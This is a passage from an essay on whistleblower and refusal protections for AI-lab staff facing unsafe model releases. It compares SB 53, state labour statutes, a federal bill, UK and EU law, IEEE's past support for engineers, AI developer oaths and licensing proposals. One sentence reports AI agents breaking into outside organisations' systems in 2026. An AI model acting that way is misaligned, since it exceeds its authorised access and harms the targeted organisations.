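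*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a harder case. A company's evaluators find that, with a little manipulation, its new model will plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. The company adds weak safeguards, releases the model and misrepresents the test results. A few months before SB 53 passed, Bullock and Arnold thought it highly uncertain whether any of this was illegal. SB 53 now forbids the misrepresentation if the risk is catastrophic. But the attacks in their example would cause tens of millions of dollars of damage, far below the law's damage threshold, so an evaluator would need reason to think that more than 50 people could die or be seriously injured.

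SB 53 makes it easier for an employee to prove that her company retaliated against her for making a protected report. She has to show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in what the company did. The company must then show, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons without the report. If the company says it dismissed her for missing deadlines, she doesn't have to prove that this was a pretext, only that her report also contributed to the dismissal. The company then has to show that it is highly probable, not just more likely than not, that it would have dismissed her for the missed deadlines alone.

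A court can award her lawyers' fees. If there is reasonable cause to think the company broke the rules, it can also order temporary relief, such as putting her back in her job, and an appeal does not suspend that order. Temporary relief could matter more to her than money, since Mehlman waited over eight years for his. SB 53 does not set damages of its own, but she keeps her remedies under other state laws.

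Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel. The company has to give the person who made a report monthly updates, and tell its officers and directors about reports every quarter, leaving out anyone the report accuses. That timetable is reasonable for a lasting problem, but it would not help much with a release only days away.

None of these provisions protects an employee for refusing.

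### Refusing an unlawful release in California

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code (reproduced by FindLaw) applies to employees in any job and covers reporting and refusal in separate subsections. Subsection (b) protects an employee who tells a government agency, her manager or a colleague with power to investigate about something she has reasonable cause to believe breaks a law or regulation. Subsection (c) protects an employee who refuses to take part in "an activity that would result in a violation" of the law.

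Subsection (c) does not mention the employee's belief. In Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles (2019), a California appeal court read it literally and held that the employee must identify the activity and the law, and that a judge decides whether the activity would have broken that law. An employee who refuses is therefore protected only if the activity would in fact have been illegal, whereas a reasonable belief is enough for one who reports a breach. This is hard on an employee who has only days to decide and no lawyer to ask.

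Three of SB 53's duties could make a release unlawful and so bring subsection (c) into play:

1. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks. If the framework requires a test before release and the company skips it, the company breaks state law.
2. A developer must publish a transparency report no later than the moment it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer must include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results.
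3. No developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and a large developer may not make one about its compliance with its framework. There is an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

The evaluator can probably use the first and the third. If the company releases the model without rerunning the pathogen test, it arguably violates its framework and therefore the statute. Publishing her signed statement in the transparency report would also be misleading. Once she has explained the problem to her manager, the company could hardly claim it acted in good faith.

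The company could argue that the later training changed too little to require a new test. SB 53 leaves each large developer to explain how it decides when a model is "substantially modified" enough to need new disclosures, so the company's own definition might settle the matter. The company could also point to vague wording in its framework, since a commitment that tests will "generally" take place is hard to break. Or it could rewrite the framework, because SB 53 gives a large developer 30 days to publish a material change and its reasons, and does not specify whether the change takes effect before publication. The better reading is that a company must follow the framework it has published, which would stop it from quietly deleting the test on Friday. But the evaluator would lose if she relied on that reading and the judge disagreed.

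Only the attorney general can sue a company for breaking these duties, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The evaluator does not need the attorney general to act, because subsection (c) depends on whether the activity would break the law, not on whether anyone enforces it.

SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to third parties, so a release only to the company's own staff does not require a transparency report. But a large developer's framework must cover decisions to use a model extensively inside the company. An employee who refuses to help violate that part of the framework has the same protection as one who refuses to help with a public launch.

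The engineer gets much less from SB 53, because it does not forbid a company to release a dangerous model. A company can measure a catastrophic risk, publish the alarming result, follow its framework and still release the model. Unless the model exceeds a limit set in the framework, he would be refusing lawful work. SB 53's protection for reports probably wouldn't cover him either, since assessing risk isn't part of his job.

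Anyone who refuses in California is better protected if she also explains why in writing. A message telling a manager that a release would break SB 53 counts as a report, which is protected as long as she reasonably believes what it says. The employer could still say that it dismissed her for leaving work undone rather than for the message, but it would have to prove that by clear and convincing evidence. Another section of the Labor Code sets the same burden of proof for claims under section 1102.5, as the California Supreme Court confirmed in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* Lawson, who sold paint, said that his manager had told him to mix slow-selling paint to the wrong shade. He refused and reported the instruction.

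Under section 1102.5 an employee can recover lawyers' fees and a civil penalty of up to $10,000, though the penalty is trivial compared with the equity that many AI staff hold. A workplace notice from CSUSB, a California state university, lists reinstatement and the return of work benefits among the other remedies.

Refusing a task has one legal advantage over reporting a danger, because refusing doesn't disclose trade secrets. Section 1102.5 lets employers act against people who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets. LawAI notes that federal law gives immunity for disclosing a trade secret only if the employee tells an official or a lawyer in confidence, solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of law. Someone who warns an outsider about a danger that breaks no law may therefore face a trade-secret claim.

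### New Jersey and New York

Mehlman won under New Jersey's Conscientious Employee Protection Act of 1986. The act protects an employee who tells a supervisor or a public body about conduct she reasonably believes is illegal or fraudulent. Its protection for refusal is wider, because she may object to, or refuse to take part in, anything she reasonably believes is illegal, fraudulent, or incompatible with "a clear mandate of public policy" on public health, safety, welfare or the environment.

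The evaluator would have a strong case there, because the Act expressly covers breaches of law that involve deceiving customers, investors or government bodies. She would need only a reasonable belief, so she would be safer than in California if she misread the law. The engineer would still need to find a clear mandate. An Assembly resolution of January 2025 urging AI companies to protect staff who raise concerns wouldn't supply one. Cortese, Hong and Lin (2025), in *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers*, describe it as non-binding, and it calls only for voluntary commitments.

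New Jersey's burden of proof is less favorable to employees than California's. Once the employer gives a lawful reason for the dismissal, the employee has to persuade the jury that retaliation made the difference. If she wins, she can recover her job, lost pay and benefits, lawyers' fees and punitive damages, but she has only a year to sue. If she sues under the Act, she also gives up overlapping claims under her contract, so she may have to choose between the statute and a protection clause.

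New York's new AI law, the RAISE Act, gives employees no direct protection. Early drafts contained whistleblower protections, but legislators removed them before passing the bill in June 2025, and the later amendments do not appear to have restored them. The June version would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to SB 53, and legislators dropped the ban. This weakened the position of employees who refuse, because under the ban an engineer who thought a release was too dangerous could have argued that it was illegal. The amended Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, much as SB 53 does.

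Section 740 of New York's Labor Law, which legislators broadened in January 2022, protects an employee who tells a supervisor or a public body about an activity that she reasonably believes either breaks the law or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It gives the same protection to an employee who "objects to, or refuses to participate in any such activity". Because "such" covers both kinds of activity, an engineer can, on the section's plain wording, refuse to work on a lawful release if he reasonably believes that it poses a danger of this kind.

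This makes New York a much better place for him than its contract case law suggested. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) also singles out New York as the exception among states that mostly protect only reports of illegality. LawAI points out that even the Illinois statute, which protects employees who disclose a substantial and specific danger in good faith, limits its refusal provision to breaches of law.

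In New York, the argument would be over whether the danger was substantial and specific. A test showing that a model can guide a novice through making a particular pathogen seems specific enough, but a general fear that each release speeds up a dangerous race between companies does not. Bullock and Arnold expect the same words in a federal bill to exclude highly speculative harms. A one in a thousand chance of a serious attack falls between these cases, and a court might well consider how many people the attack could kill.

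New York's Section 740 covers former employees and many individual contractors. An employee has two years to sue. If she wins, the court can order lost pay, reinstatement (or pay in place of it), lawyers' fees, a penalty of up to $10,000 and, if the retaliation was wilful or malicious, punitive damages. The law lacks California's more favourable burden of proof for employees, so an employer with a plausible pretext is more likely to win than it would be in California.

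### The federal bill

No general federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers, although specific statutes protect employees in some industries. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) lists aviation, food safety, nuclear power and mining as examples. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a whistleblower bill for AI employees, backed by three Republicans, including Grassley, and three Democrats.

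The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, would cover current and former employees and independent contractors of almost any business. The labour-law blog OnLabor observes that this is a far larger group than SB 53 protects. Those covered could report security lapses that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, breaches of federal law connected with AI, and "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They would need only a reasonable belief that the problem was real, and could report it to a regulator, law enforcement, Congress, a supervisor or a colleague with power to act.

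The bill therefore covers dangers that break no law, and it sets no minimum number of deaths. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, object to the words "failure to appropriately respond". They argue that an employee would have to establish both a danger and an inadequate response, and that an employer could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic. An AI company would point to its safeguards. The objection is somewhat overstated, since the bill also protects reports of conduct that an employee reasonably believes fits the definition. But she would still need reasonable grounds for thinking the safeguards inadequate, which she would not need if the phrase were removed.

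Under the bill, an employee would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to federal court if it had not decided within 180 days. The option of going to court is valuable because the department can be slow. Wilson and colleagues report that it took nearly four years to investigate a complaint by the Boeing whistleblower John Barnett. The bill borrows its procedure from the aviation statute, including a burden of proof like California's and apparently a 90-day deadline for the first complaint. An employee who won would get her job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first.

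The bill does not protect refusal. Wilson and colleagues write that aviation employees may refuse work they reasonably believe would violate aviation rules. The bill's sponsors copied only the aviation statute's procedure. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone who refuses an order they reasonably believe would require them to break federal law or a state AI law. They note that federal employees already have a similar right. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026), from a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, recommends the same protection.

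That amendment would help the evaluator, because she would no longer have to be right about the law, but not the engineer, whose employer has not ordered him to break any law. New York's statute already gives him more protection than even the bill's strongest supporters are asking for.

In August 2026 Sayidali and colleagues urged three other changes. They want Congress to forbid companies from imposing silencing agreements, since people who don't know an agreement is unenforceable will still obey it. They want protection for unpaid outside testers, whom a company can punish by cutting off their access to its models. And they want the bill to name equity clawbacks as a form of retaliation, so employees don't have to wait years for a court to decide whether they count. Naming clawbacks would be just as useful to employees who refused to work on a release, if the bill covered refusal.

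The National Whistleblower Center, which campaigns for the bill, lists both the Senate and House versions as pending. They will lapse unless the current Congress passes them before it ends on 3 January 2027. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also offered nearly identical wording as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

### Whether Congress could override the states

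SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts (overrides) it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. The contract exception might matter for a model built for the armed forces.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would suspend some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes the affected laws as those "targeting the development of AI models". Obernolte also introduced the House version of the whistleblower bill, so he evidently sees no conflict between protecting staff and restraining the states.

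Section 1102.5, section 740 and the New Jersey Act apply to every industry, so a ban in those words should leave them in force. But California's protection for refusal could shrink. The evaluator's refusal is protected because SB 53 makes it unlawful for her company to break its framework. If Congress suspended that duty, section 1102.5 would remain, but she would have no breach of law to cite. The draft would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and she could cite that federal duty instead if it was specific enough. New York's engineer would lose the least protection, since his claim is based on danger.

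The draft is only a proposal, and Cortese and colleagues recall that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in 2025 against an earlier attempt to block state AI regulation. Even so, a protection clause should not define a protected refusal only in terms of SB 53.

### Britain and the European Union

British law already protected much of this kind of reporting before Sulston made his proposal. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers who disclose information that they reasonably believe shows a breach of a legal obligation, or a likely danger to anyone's health or safety, even if nothing illegal is involved. Since 2013 the worker must also reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest. A warning about an unsafe AI model would easily meet that requirement.

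However, the Act protects disclosures, and a refusal is not a disclosure. In 2001, a scientist whose employer wanted her to withhold part of the truth was protected if she reported this, but not if she only declined to sign. Explaining the refusal adds only limited protection. In Bolton School v Evans, a teacher broke into his school's computer system to show that it was insecure. The Court of Appeal held that the school could discipline him for the break-in without punishing him for what he had disclosed. An AI company could similarly try to argue that it disciplined an engineer for refusing to work, not for explaining why.

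A different rule, in the Employment Rights Act 1996, does protect some refusals. An employer may not dismiss an employee for taking "appropriate steps to protect himself or other persons" from a danger that he reasonably believes is serious and imminent. In Masiak v City Restaurants (1999), a chef refused to cook chicken that he thought was unfit to eat. The appeal tribunal held that "other persons" could include members of the public. The chef's position is much like the engineer's, since each refuses to supply something he thinks will hurt customers or others.

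The word "imminent" makes this protection hard to apply to AI releases. A model that can run damaging cyberattacks as soon as the public has access might qualify as an imminent danger on the day of release, but a model that could help someone build a weapon over many months probably would not, even though the eventual harm might be far worse. A researcher who refuses to train a model that is a year from release has almost no chance of being protected.

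Dismissing someone for whistleblowing or for relying on the danger rule is automatically unfair, however short their service, and compensation is uncapped. The employer normally has to prove its reason for a dismissal, but an employee too new to have ordinary unfair-dismissal rights must prove the reason herself. A whistleblower can also ask a tribunal, within seven days of dismissal, to continue her contract and pay until the hearing, but an employee who relies on the danger rule cannot.

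In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has covered reports of AI Act infringements since 2 August 2026. It protects employees, contractors, volunteers and job applicants, among others, if they have reasonable grounds to believe that what they report is true. If a person shows that she reported a breach and then suffered harm, the court presumes retaliation and the employer must justify its action. This burden of proof is more favourable to the person reporting than that of any other law discussed here. Each member state applies the Directive through its own legislation, which also sets the compensation.

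The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Releasing a model with a serious risk that the company has done little to address may therefore be illegal in the EU even when it would be legal in California, and an employee could report it as an infringement. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many rules for high-risk AI systems, but its proposal left the whistleblower provision and the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks in place. The Directive does not protect refusal, so an engineer in Dublin or Paris who declined to work on the release would have to rely on national employment law.

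### Three releases compared

The table shows how these laws apply to three kinds of release: an unlawful one, one that breaks the company's safety framework but no other rule, and a lawful one that the employee judges too dangerous. California prohibits the second kind for large developers where the framework deals with catastrophic risk, and New York will do so in January 2027.

| Law | Unlawful release | Release that breaks the framework | Lawful release judged too dangerous |
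|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Reporting only, by risk staff, if the release breaks SB 53 or poses a catastrophic risk | Reporting only, by risk staff of large developers | Reporting only, by risk staff, if the risk is catastrophic |
| California, section 1102.5 | Reporting and refusal; a person who refuses must be right about the law | The same, if SB 53 makes the breach unlawful | Neither |
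| New Jersey, 1986 Act | Reporting and refusal | Refusal, if the breach deceives people unlawfully or offends a clear mandate of public policy | Refusal, if there is a clear mandate of public policy |
| New York, section 740 | Reporting and refusal | Both, if the breach is unlawful or the danger is substantial and specific | Both, if the danger is substantial and specific |
| Federal bill (not law) | Reporting only, if the release breaks federal law or the danger is substantial and specific | Reporting only, on the same conditions | Reporting only, if the company has not responded appropriately to a substantial and specific danger |
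| UK, 1998 Act | Reporting only | Reporting only, if the breach is unlawful or endangers someone | Reporting only |
| UK, danger rule | Refusal, if the danger is serious and imminent | Refusal, on the same condition | Refusal, on the same condition |
| EU Directive | Reporting only, if the release breaks the AI Act or other EU law the Directive covers | Reporting only, on the same condition | None, unless the danger itself amounts to a breach |

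## Who would stand behind the oath

Outside New York, statutes give little protection to an engineer who refuses to work on a lawful but dangerous release. A professional body could provide some of the help that the law does not, but AI developers have no such body with power over the whole field. Most people who have written oaths for AI developers do not say who should create such a body.

### What a body can do for a member in trouble

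The simplest help a professional body could give is a ruling on what the oath requires. If it had published guidance saying that further training makes an earlier test out of date, the evaluator could show it to her manager, who would find it harder to dismiss her refusal as a personal scruple. The guidance would also give a New Jersey judge something more precise than a promise to do no harm. But the evaluator needs it before Monday's release, so a committee that takes months to answer would not help her.

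A body can also investigate a dispute and publish what it finds, although a private society cannot normally make a company hand over records. It can file a brief in court, as IEEE did for the BART engineers. It can pay a member's lawyer or replace her lost salary. It can press the employer privately through a mediator or publicly by condemning its actions.

Meanwhile, the company can have a willing colleague sign the statement. A professional body can prevent that only if the law reserves the work for licensed people and the body can revoke the licence of anyone who does it improperly.

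### Money for people who leave

The Institute for Social Inventions' oath, which Regan reprints, commits scientists, engineers and executives to apply their skills "with the utmost respect for the well-being of humanity" and not to let "nationality, politics, prejudice, or material advancement" come between their work and that duty. The Institute worried that people who kept the oath would lose their jobs. It thought professional associations might be able to press employers if the oath became part of graduation ceremonies.

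The writer Robert Jungk and his colleagues in Austria had looked for a more practical answer. They first considered an insurance scheme that would pay "conscience money" to scientists who left research jobs for ethical reasons, but it proved too costly.

One likely reason is that the people who expect to resign are the most eager to buy such insurance. Suppose a company has 2,000 researchers, 40 of them resign on principle each year, and the scheme pays each one a year's salary. If all 2,000 join, each must pay 2% of their salary to cover the cost. If only the 200 most troubled join, including all 40 who resign, each must pay 20%. The insurer would also have to decide who had left on principle and who was about to lose the job anyway.

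Jungk's group set up a fund instead. Anyone could pay into it, and the money would finance alternative institutes to employ the "refugee" scientists. Regan reported in 2000 that the continent had four or five of these institutes, though his source was the Institute for Social Inventions, which was promoting the idea. Such a fund gets useful work for its money and doesn't have to judge whether each applicant was right about her former employer. An AI version might pay for an independent laboratory that tests models.

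Both schemes help people who resign. For an evaluator who wants to refuse one task and keep her job, they only reduce the harm of being fired, though that may make her more willing to refuse.

### How IEEE came to support engineers, and stopped

IEEE tried to help engineers in disputes with their employers, and for about twenty years it had a committee to do this. Much of what is known about this work comes from Walter Elden, a retired engineer who served on the committee from 1996 to 1998 and has campaigned to restore its work. In 2017, he, Unger and four colleagues wrote a history, *Key Milestones Missing From an Ethics Support Timeline on The Institute*, published in IEEE Spectrum.

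On 25 March 1974, IEEE's Committee on Social Implications of Technology voted unanimously for a system to support engineers whose ethical conduct had put them in jeopardy. The committee suggested mediation, formal investigations with published findings, litigation and "public condemnation of unfair employer practices". The BART brief followed in 1975. Members of IEEE's main board then wanted a procedure only for disciplining members who broke the code of ethics, while IEEE's United States Activities Board also wanted to support members who followed it. In 1978 the main board agreed to do both and created the Member Conduct Committee for the work.

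The committee's first support case was Virginia Edgerton's. She had warned the head of a New York City police dispatch system about a fault that degraded the service, and lost her job. According to ETHW's *IEEE's Concerned Ethics Volunteers CEV*, a page on an engineering history wiki, she telephoned Elden for help in 1977. The board approved support for her in 1979. The Member Conduct Committee did not publicise the decision, but the committee that had passed the 1974 resolution did.

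IEEE later supported Salvador Castro, who had objected to a defective breathing device for infants. Elden (2015), in *An Input to the Task Force To Restore IEEE Ethics Advice*, counts BART, Edgerton and Castro as the three major cases in which IEEE backed engineers. In all three, the employer had fired the engineers before IEEE stepped in, so even at its most active, IEEE helped engineers dispute their dismissals but did little to keep them in their jobs.

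IEEE opened a telephone hotline in 1996 that could have reached engineers earlier. Its staff advised callers and referred some of them to the committee. In 1998 Martha Sloan, a former IEEE president who chaired the committee, proposed mediation or arbitration, a panel of experts to hear disputes, and advice on how to avoid having to blow the whistle. Her proposal is much closer to what the AI evaluator needs, but the board never adopted it. During 1997 and 1998 IEEE closed the hotline and ended its legal support fund and its other help for engineers in dispute with employers.

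In 2005 the board added a sentence to the committee's operations manual saying that the committee "shall not be involved in employee-employer disputes". When Elden asked a senior staff member whether this meant only union bargaining, she said it also covered professional and ethical disputes. The rule seems to have described existing practice by then. A former chairman told Elden that in his six years on the committee, nobody had referred such a dispute to it.

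Elden blames managers and business people in IEEE's leadership. In ETHW's *Challenges IEEE Faced Supporting Ethical Behavior and Professionalism*, he recalls a former president, an industry executive, telling the committee that IEEE should not come between an engineer and an employer on ethical matters. Elden is hardly neutral, since IEEE ended his five-year term after three years and he believes his views were the reason. One executive's remark also doesn't prove why a whole board acted, but Elden's group says the board never published its reasons and that repeated requests for them went unanswered.

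IEEE could have given respectable reasons. Its members include both managers and the engineers who work for them, so a dispute at work can set one member against another. An investigation without access to company records may reach the wrong conclusion, and a society that publicly condemns an employer may be sued. A body for AI developers would face all of these problems, and it would be in a weaker position than IEEE if it depended on a handful of AI companies for its members and money.

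### What IEEE offers now

IEEE's bylaws (2022) still say that it "may offer support" to engineers and scientists whose livelihoods are at risk because they followed its code of ethics. Elden argued that this bylaw outranks the operations manual and makes the 2005 ban void. He may be right, but the bylaw only permits IEEE to offer support and doesn't entitle engineers to it. The bylaws also allow IEEE to send employee-related disputes to another part of the organisation. IEEE's *Member Conduct Committee*, which describes the committee's current work, covers ethics policy, education and discipline but doesn't mention help against employers.

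A member also cannot bring a complaint against the company itself. IEEE's *Ethics Reporting Line FAQ* (2021) allows complaints only against members, staff and people taking part in IEEE activities. An engineer might be able to complain about her manager if he is a member, because IEEE's code of conduct (2014) commits members not to retaliate against anyone who reports a breach of the code of ethics. But that commitment protects people who report a breach, and she has only refused to work on the release. The heaviest penalty is expulsion, which requires a two-thirds vote of a hearing board and another of the board of directors. An expelled manager could keep working in AI, since nobody needs to belong to IEEE to build an AI model.

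As a remedy, Elden proposes writing the duty of support into IEEE's constitution, which only a vote of the members can change. A body for AI developers should likewise have rules that prevent its board from closing the legal fund. The rules should also require the body to consider an urgent request within a day or two, before the employer has fired anyone.

### The oaths written for AI developers

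Several people have drafted oaths specifically for AI developers. Weaver's *Everything Is Not Terminator* (2020) contains one with ten promises and reprints three others: a 2004 pledge for software engineers by Phillip Laplante, a version of the doctors' oath by the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, and a contract for students at The Academy.ai, a school in Barcelona. Siafakas (2021), a physician at the University of Crete, published another in *Do we need a Hippocratic Oath for artificial intelligence scientists?* *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say*, by the surgeon Suskind (2025), presents the Hinton Oath, which she named after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. OCTAI's *Oxford Oath and open letter text* comes from a theology and AI project at Oxford University.

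| Oath | Duty closest to a release decision | Protection for those who keep it | Who would administer it | Who has sworn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplante | "to not knowingly adopt any harmful practice" | None | Not specified | Nobody named |
| Etzioni | "tread with care in matters of life and death" | None | Not specified | Nobody named |
| The Academy.ai | "consider the impact of my models and disobey unjust requests" | None | The school | Its students, who must sign |
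| Weaver | "minimize and reduce any harmful effects my work may produce" | None | Employers, universities and government agencies | Nobody named |
| Siafakas | "consider all ethical implications before taking any action" | None in the text | Universities, or whoever issues a licence | Nobody named |
| Suskind | "not create tools that cannot be overseen, controlled, or reversed" | None | Not specified | Nobody named |
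| OCTAI | "make my work governable and an enabler of proper human judgement" | None | Not settled; the text calls for witnesses | Nobody named; the draft leaves formal swearing for later |

None of them contains a protection clause. Siafakas comes closest to noticing the problem. He lists protection from "malicious employers, corporations, or governments" among the benefits of his oath, but nothing in the text provides it. The oath requires people to take all necessary steps against professional misconduct "even if my life is in danger", and he suggests that anyone who breaks it could lose the right to work in AI. An employee who kept the oath to protect her career would still risk her job. Siafakas accepts that personal responsibility is not enough, and calls for regulators with influence over funding, and possibly a treaty that a world court would enforce.

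Weaver, a lawyer, wants the oath to have legal force, but his method mostly helps the employer. Companies would require new staff to take the oath and would put it in the employee handbook, making it a condition of employment to keep it. One of the ten promises is to be able to explain how one's work "produces any particular output". Nobody can fully do that for a large AI model, so every developer would be in breach from the first day, and a company could use that breach as a pretext for dismissal. A handbook that includes an oath should also include the company's promise not to punish people for keeping it.

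Suskind's duty is the most useful for an engineer facing a release, because part of it is easy to check. A company cannot recall published model files, so an engineer who had sworn Suskind's oath could refuse to publish them without predicting how people would use them. But a strict reading would also forbid publishing the files of a harmless model. Whether a company can oversee or control a model is much more open to argument.

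The Oxford Oath suits the evaluator better, since it promises "honesty in how I describe my work". The open letter that serves as its preamble also acknowledges that people vary widely in how free they are to speak out. When conscience and professional demands conflict, signatories promise to "exercise wisdom in giving voice to conscience". This is sensible advice, but it is about speaking rather than refusing, and it leaves each employee to work out alone what she can safely say. Only The Academy.ai's contract tells people to disobey, and it doesn't specify who decides whether a request is unjust. The school presumably has no hold over its students after they leave.

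The number of competing texts is a problem for an employee. The investor Spiros Margaris told D'Agostino (2022), in *Do scientists need an AI Hippocratic oath?*, that he would allow as many definitions as people come up with, whereas Siafakas wanted a single universal oath. Siafakas has the better argument, because a professional body can interpret a single text and a judge can recognise it, while an employer facing seven can cite whichever seems to permit the release. Valerie Pasquarella, an environmental professor and visiting researcher at Google, told D'Agostino that AI researchers, unlike doctors, don't need a licence to practise, which is a deeper difficulty.

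### How a licence would change a refusal

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, argues in her 2025 article *AI's Hippocratic Oath* that the United States should require a licence to build commercial AI products. Engineers would need approved training, and professional bodies would write detailed technical and ethical standards. A board could fine engineers who broke these standards or take away their licences, and people harmed by careless work could sue the engineers for malpractice.

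Sharma returned to the idea in an interview after AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems in 2026. She said a profession would let engineers "dissent from a top-down order without having to resign" (Gosier, 2026, *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic ‘Oath’ for Developers*). A self-governing association would set standards, investigate, discipline and protect members. This is close to what Sulston wanted, but adds an institution. Sharma proposed the ethos of an oath but no wording for one.

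The main attraction of a licence is that it makes it harder for a company to replace an employee who refuses. Suppose 20 people at a company can open access to a model, and each has a 90% chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that all 20 refuse is 0.9^20, or about 12%. The company therefore has about an 88% chance of finding someone willing, even though nearly everyone objects. Pierce's employer had no trouble carrying on without her. If all 20 would lose their licences by breaking the same rule, their answers are no longer independent, and asking another person is unlikely to help the company.

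Sharma gives the example of a profession that forbids publishing the files of highly capable models because it considers this against the public interest. Meta, she writes, could not then force its employees to commit malpractice. Similarly, a hospital cannot force a doctor to see twice as many patients as she can safely treat. But a rule that binds Meta's engineers doesn't by itself stop Meta from firing them. Sheila Horn's ethical duties as a doctor did not protect her job at the New York Times. To protect engineers, a licensing law would have to forbid companies from punishing them for obeying the profession's standards.

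Even without such a ban, a licence would strengthen a claim under California's section 1102.5. If the licensing standards had the force of law and prohibited the release, the engineer could cite them as the law he had refused to break.

This works only if the standards prohibit the release. If they merely allow engineers to refuse, another engineer can still accept the work. The law must also reserve the task for licensed people. Otherwise the company can give it to an unlicensed person or an AI agent. The simplest solution is probably to require a licensed person's signature before any release.

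Sharma similarly thinks the person who gives final approval to an AI product should answer for everything from the choice of data to the safety tests. A professional committee applied the same principle to engineers after two walkways collapsed at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City in 1981, killing 114 people. An engineer argued that each person on the project was responsible for his own part, but the committee held that the engineer whose seal approved the final design answered for all of it. Someone with that responsibility for an AI product would have a strong reason to refuse to sign if a test was out of date, but the company would have an equally strong reason to choose someone easy-going for the job. The board would therefore need to discipline careless signatories even when nothing had gone wrong.

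A signature like this is a veto, so it again raises Wolpert's objection that experts should not make ethical decisions for the public on their own. Sharma would put members of the public on the licensing board. This answers the objection better than any private oath could, because the veto would then depend on published rules rather than one engineer's conscience.

The proposal may leave out some of the people who most need it. Sharma would exempt research laboratories because they are not building products for the public, and would let the board decide whether testing a model counts as AI engineering. If the board decided that it does not, neither the evaluator nor her replacement would have a licence. A company could also describe months of training as research and bring in licensed staff only at the end.

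### The objections to licensing

The most serious objection is that AI engineers have no agreed standard to enforce. The legal scholar Bryan Choi doubts that courts should hold them to a professional standard of care, because the field is young and its members disagree about good practice. Sharma replies that licensing would force engineers to develop standards. She argues that medicine, accounting and law also depend on judgment, and that standards can set a minimum without answering every question. She points to the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders, which took thousands of experts six years to produce.

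Six years is a long time in AI, and her account of malpractice raises another problem. Courts would judge engineers by what responsible members of the profession customarily do, and following a respectable minority opinion would not be malpractice. This is meant to protect people who try new methods, but it would also protect an engineer who releases a model that some respected engineers think is safe and others think is dangerous. An engineer who objects would then be in Pierce's position, with a colleague who disagrees and no rule against the release. Licensing would help most with practices that nearly everyone condemns, such as certifying a test that the team did not run on the final model.

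Critics of licensing also say that it keeps people out of work and raises prices without improving quality. Sharma concedes that some American rules are absurd, such as those that require cosmetologists to train for, on average, ten times as many days as emergency medical technicians. But she replies that even harsh critics accept licences where customers cannot judge the quality of the work, as is the case with AI. She adds that a licence would help engineers leave large companies and start their own, because they could show it to investors as proof of competence. That would also help someone who had fallen out with an employer over a refusal, unless the board had sided with the employer.

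Whether the board would stand behind the oath depends on who controls it. Sharma worries mostly that engineers would protect themselves, as doctors have done by restricting entry to the profession and going easy on bad colleagues. Her remedies are proper funding, open proceedings, public members, equal numbers of practising and non-practising engineers on the board, and possibly enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair competition. She also relies on a 2015 Supreme Court decision that lets people bring competition claims against licensing boards unless the state has clearly authorised and actively supervised the boards' actions.

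These remedies deal less well with capture by employers, which is what Elden thinks happened at IEEE, because a non-practising engineer may be a company executive. And if the government had not supervised a board's ban on a dangerous type of release, a company could use the 2015 decision to challenge the ban as anticompetitive. Sharma says licensing covers every other kind of engineering, but Elden points out that American engineers employed in industry have long been exempt. He says businesses secured the exemption by arguing that the company would be liable for any mistakes. AI companies could make the same argument, and if they won, the licence would cover almost none of the people who prepare their releases.

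Companies might also move the work abroad. The federal licence Sharma wants would stop them from escaping to another state but not to another country. When Gosier asked her about slowing AI development, she said that China was producing models of comparable power and had little incentive to stop without a multilateral agreement. The same difficulty applies to her licence. Congress could reduce the problem by requiring a licensed engineer's approval for any model that a company sells in the United States, wherever its staff built it. The rule would not affect models released only elsewhere, and it would be very hard to enforce against model files that anyone can download.

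## What an AI company would have to promise

Even without a licensing law, an AI company could protect employees who refuse to work on unsafe releases. It would have to promise not to retaliate against them, and they would have to be able to enforce that promise. The company also could not be free to withdraw it when a release becomes contentious. It would also have to give up powers it holds under other agreements with these employees, as OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements showed.

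### Four ways to make the promise

The promise is most secure as a term in each employee's contract. She can sue if the company breaks it, and the company cannot change it without her agreement. But in an at-will job, the company can offer her a new contract without the term and dismiss her if she won't sign, so the term has to forbid that too. It should also state what she receives if the company breaks it, because courts seldom order an employer to take someone back for breach of contract, and an employee whom the company could have dismissed the next day for some other reason may struggle to prove a large loss.

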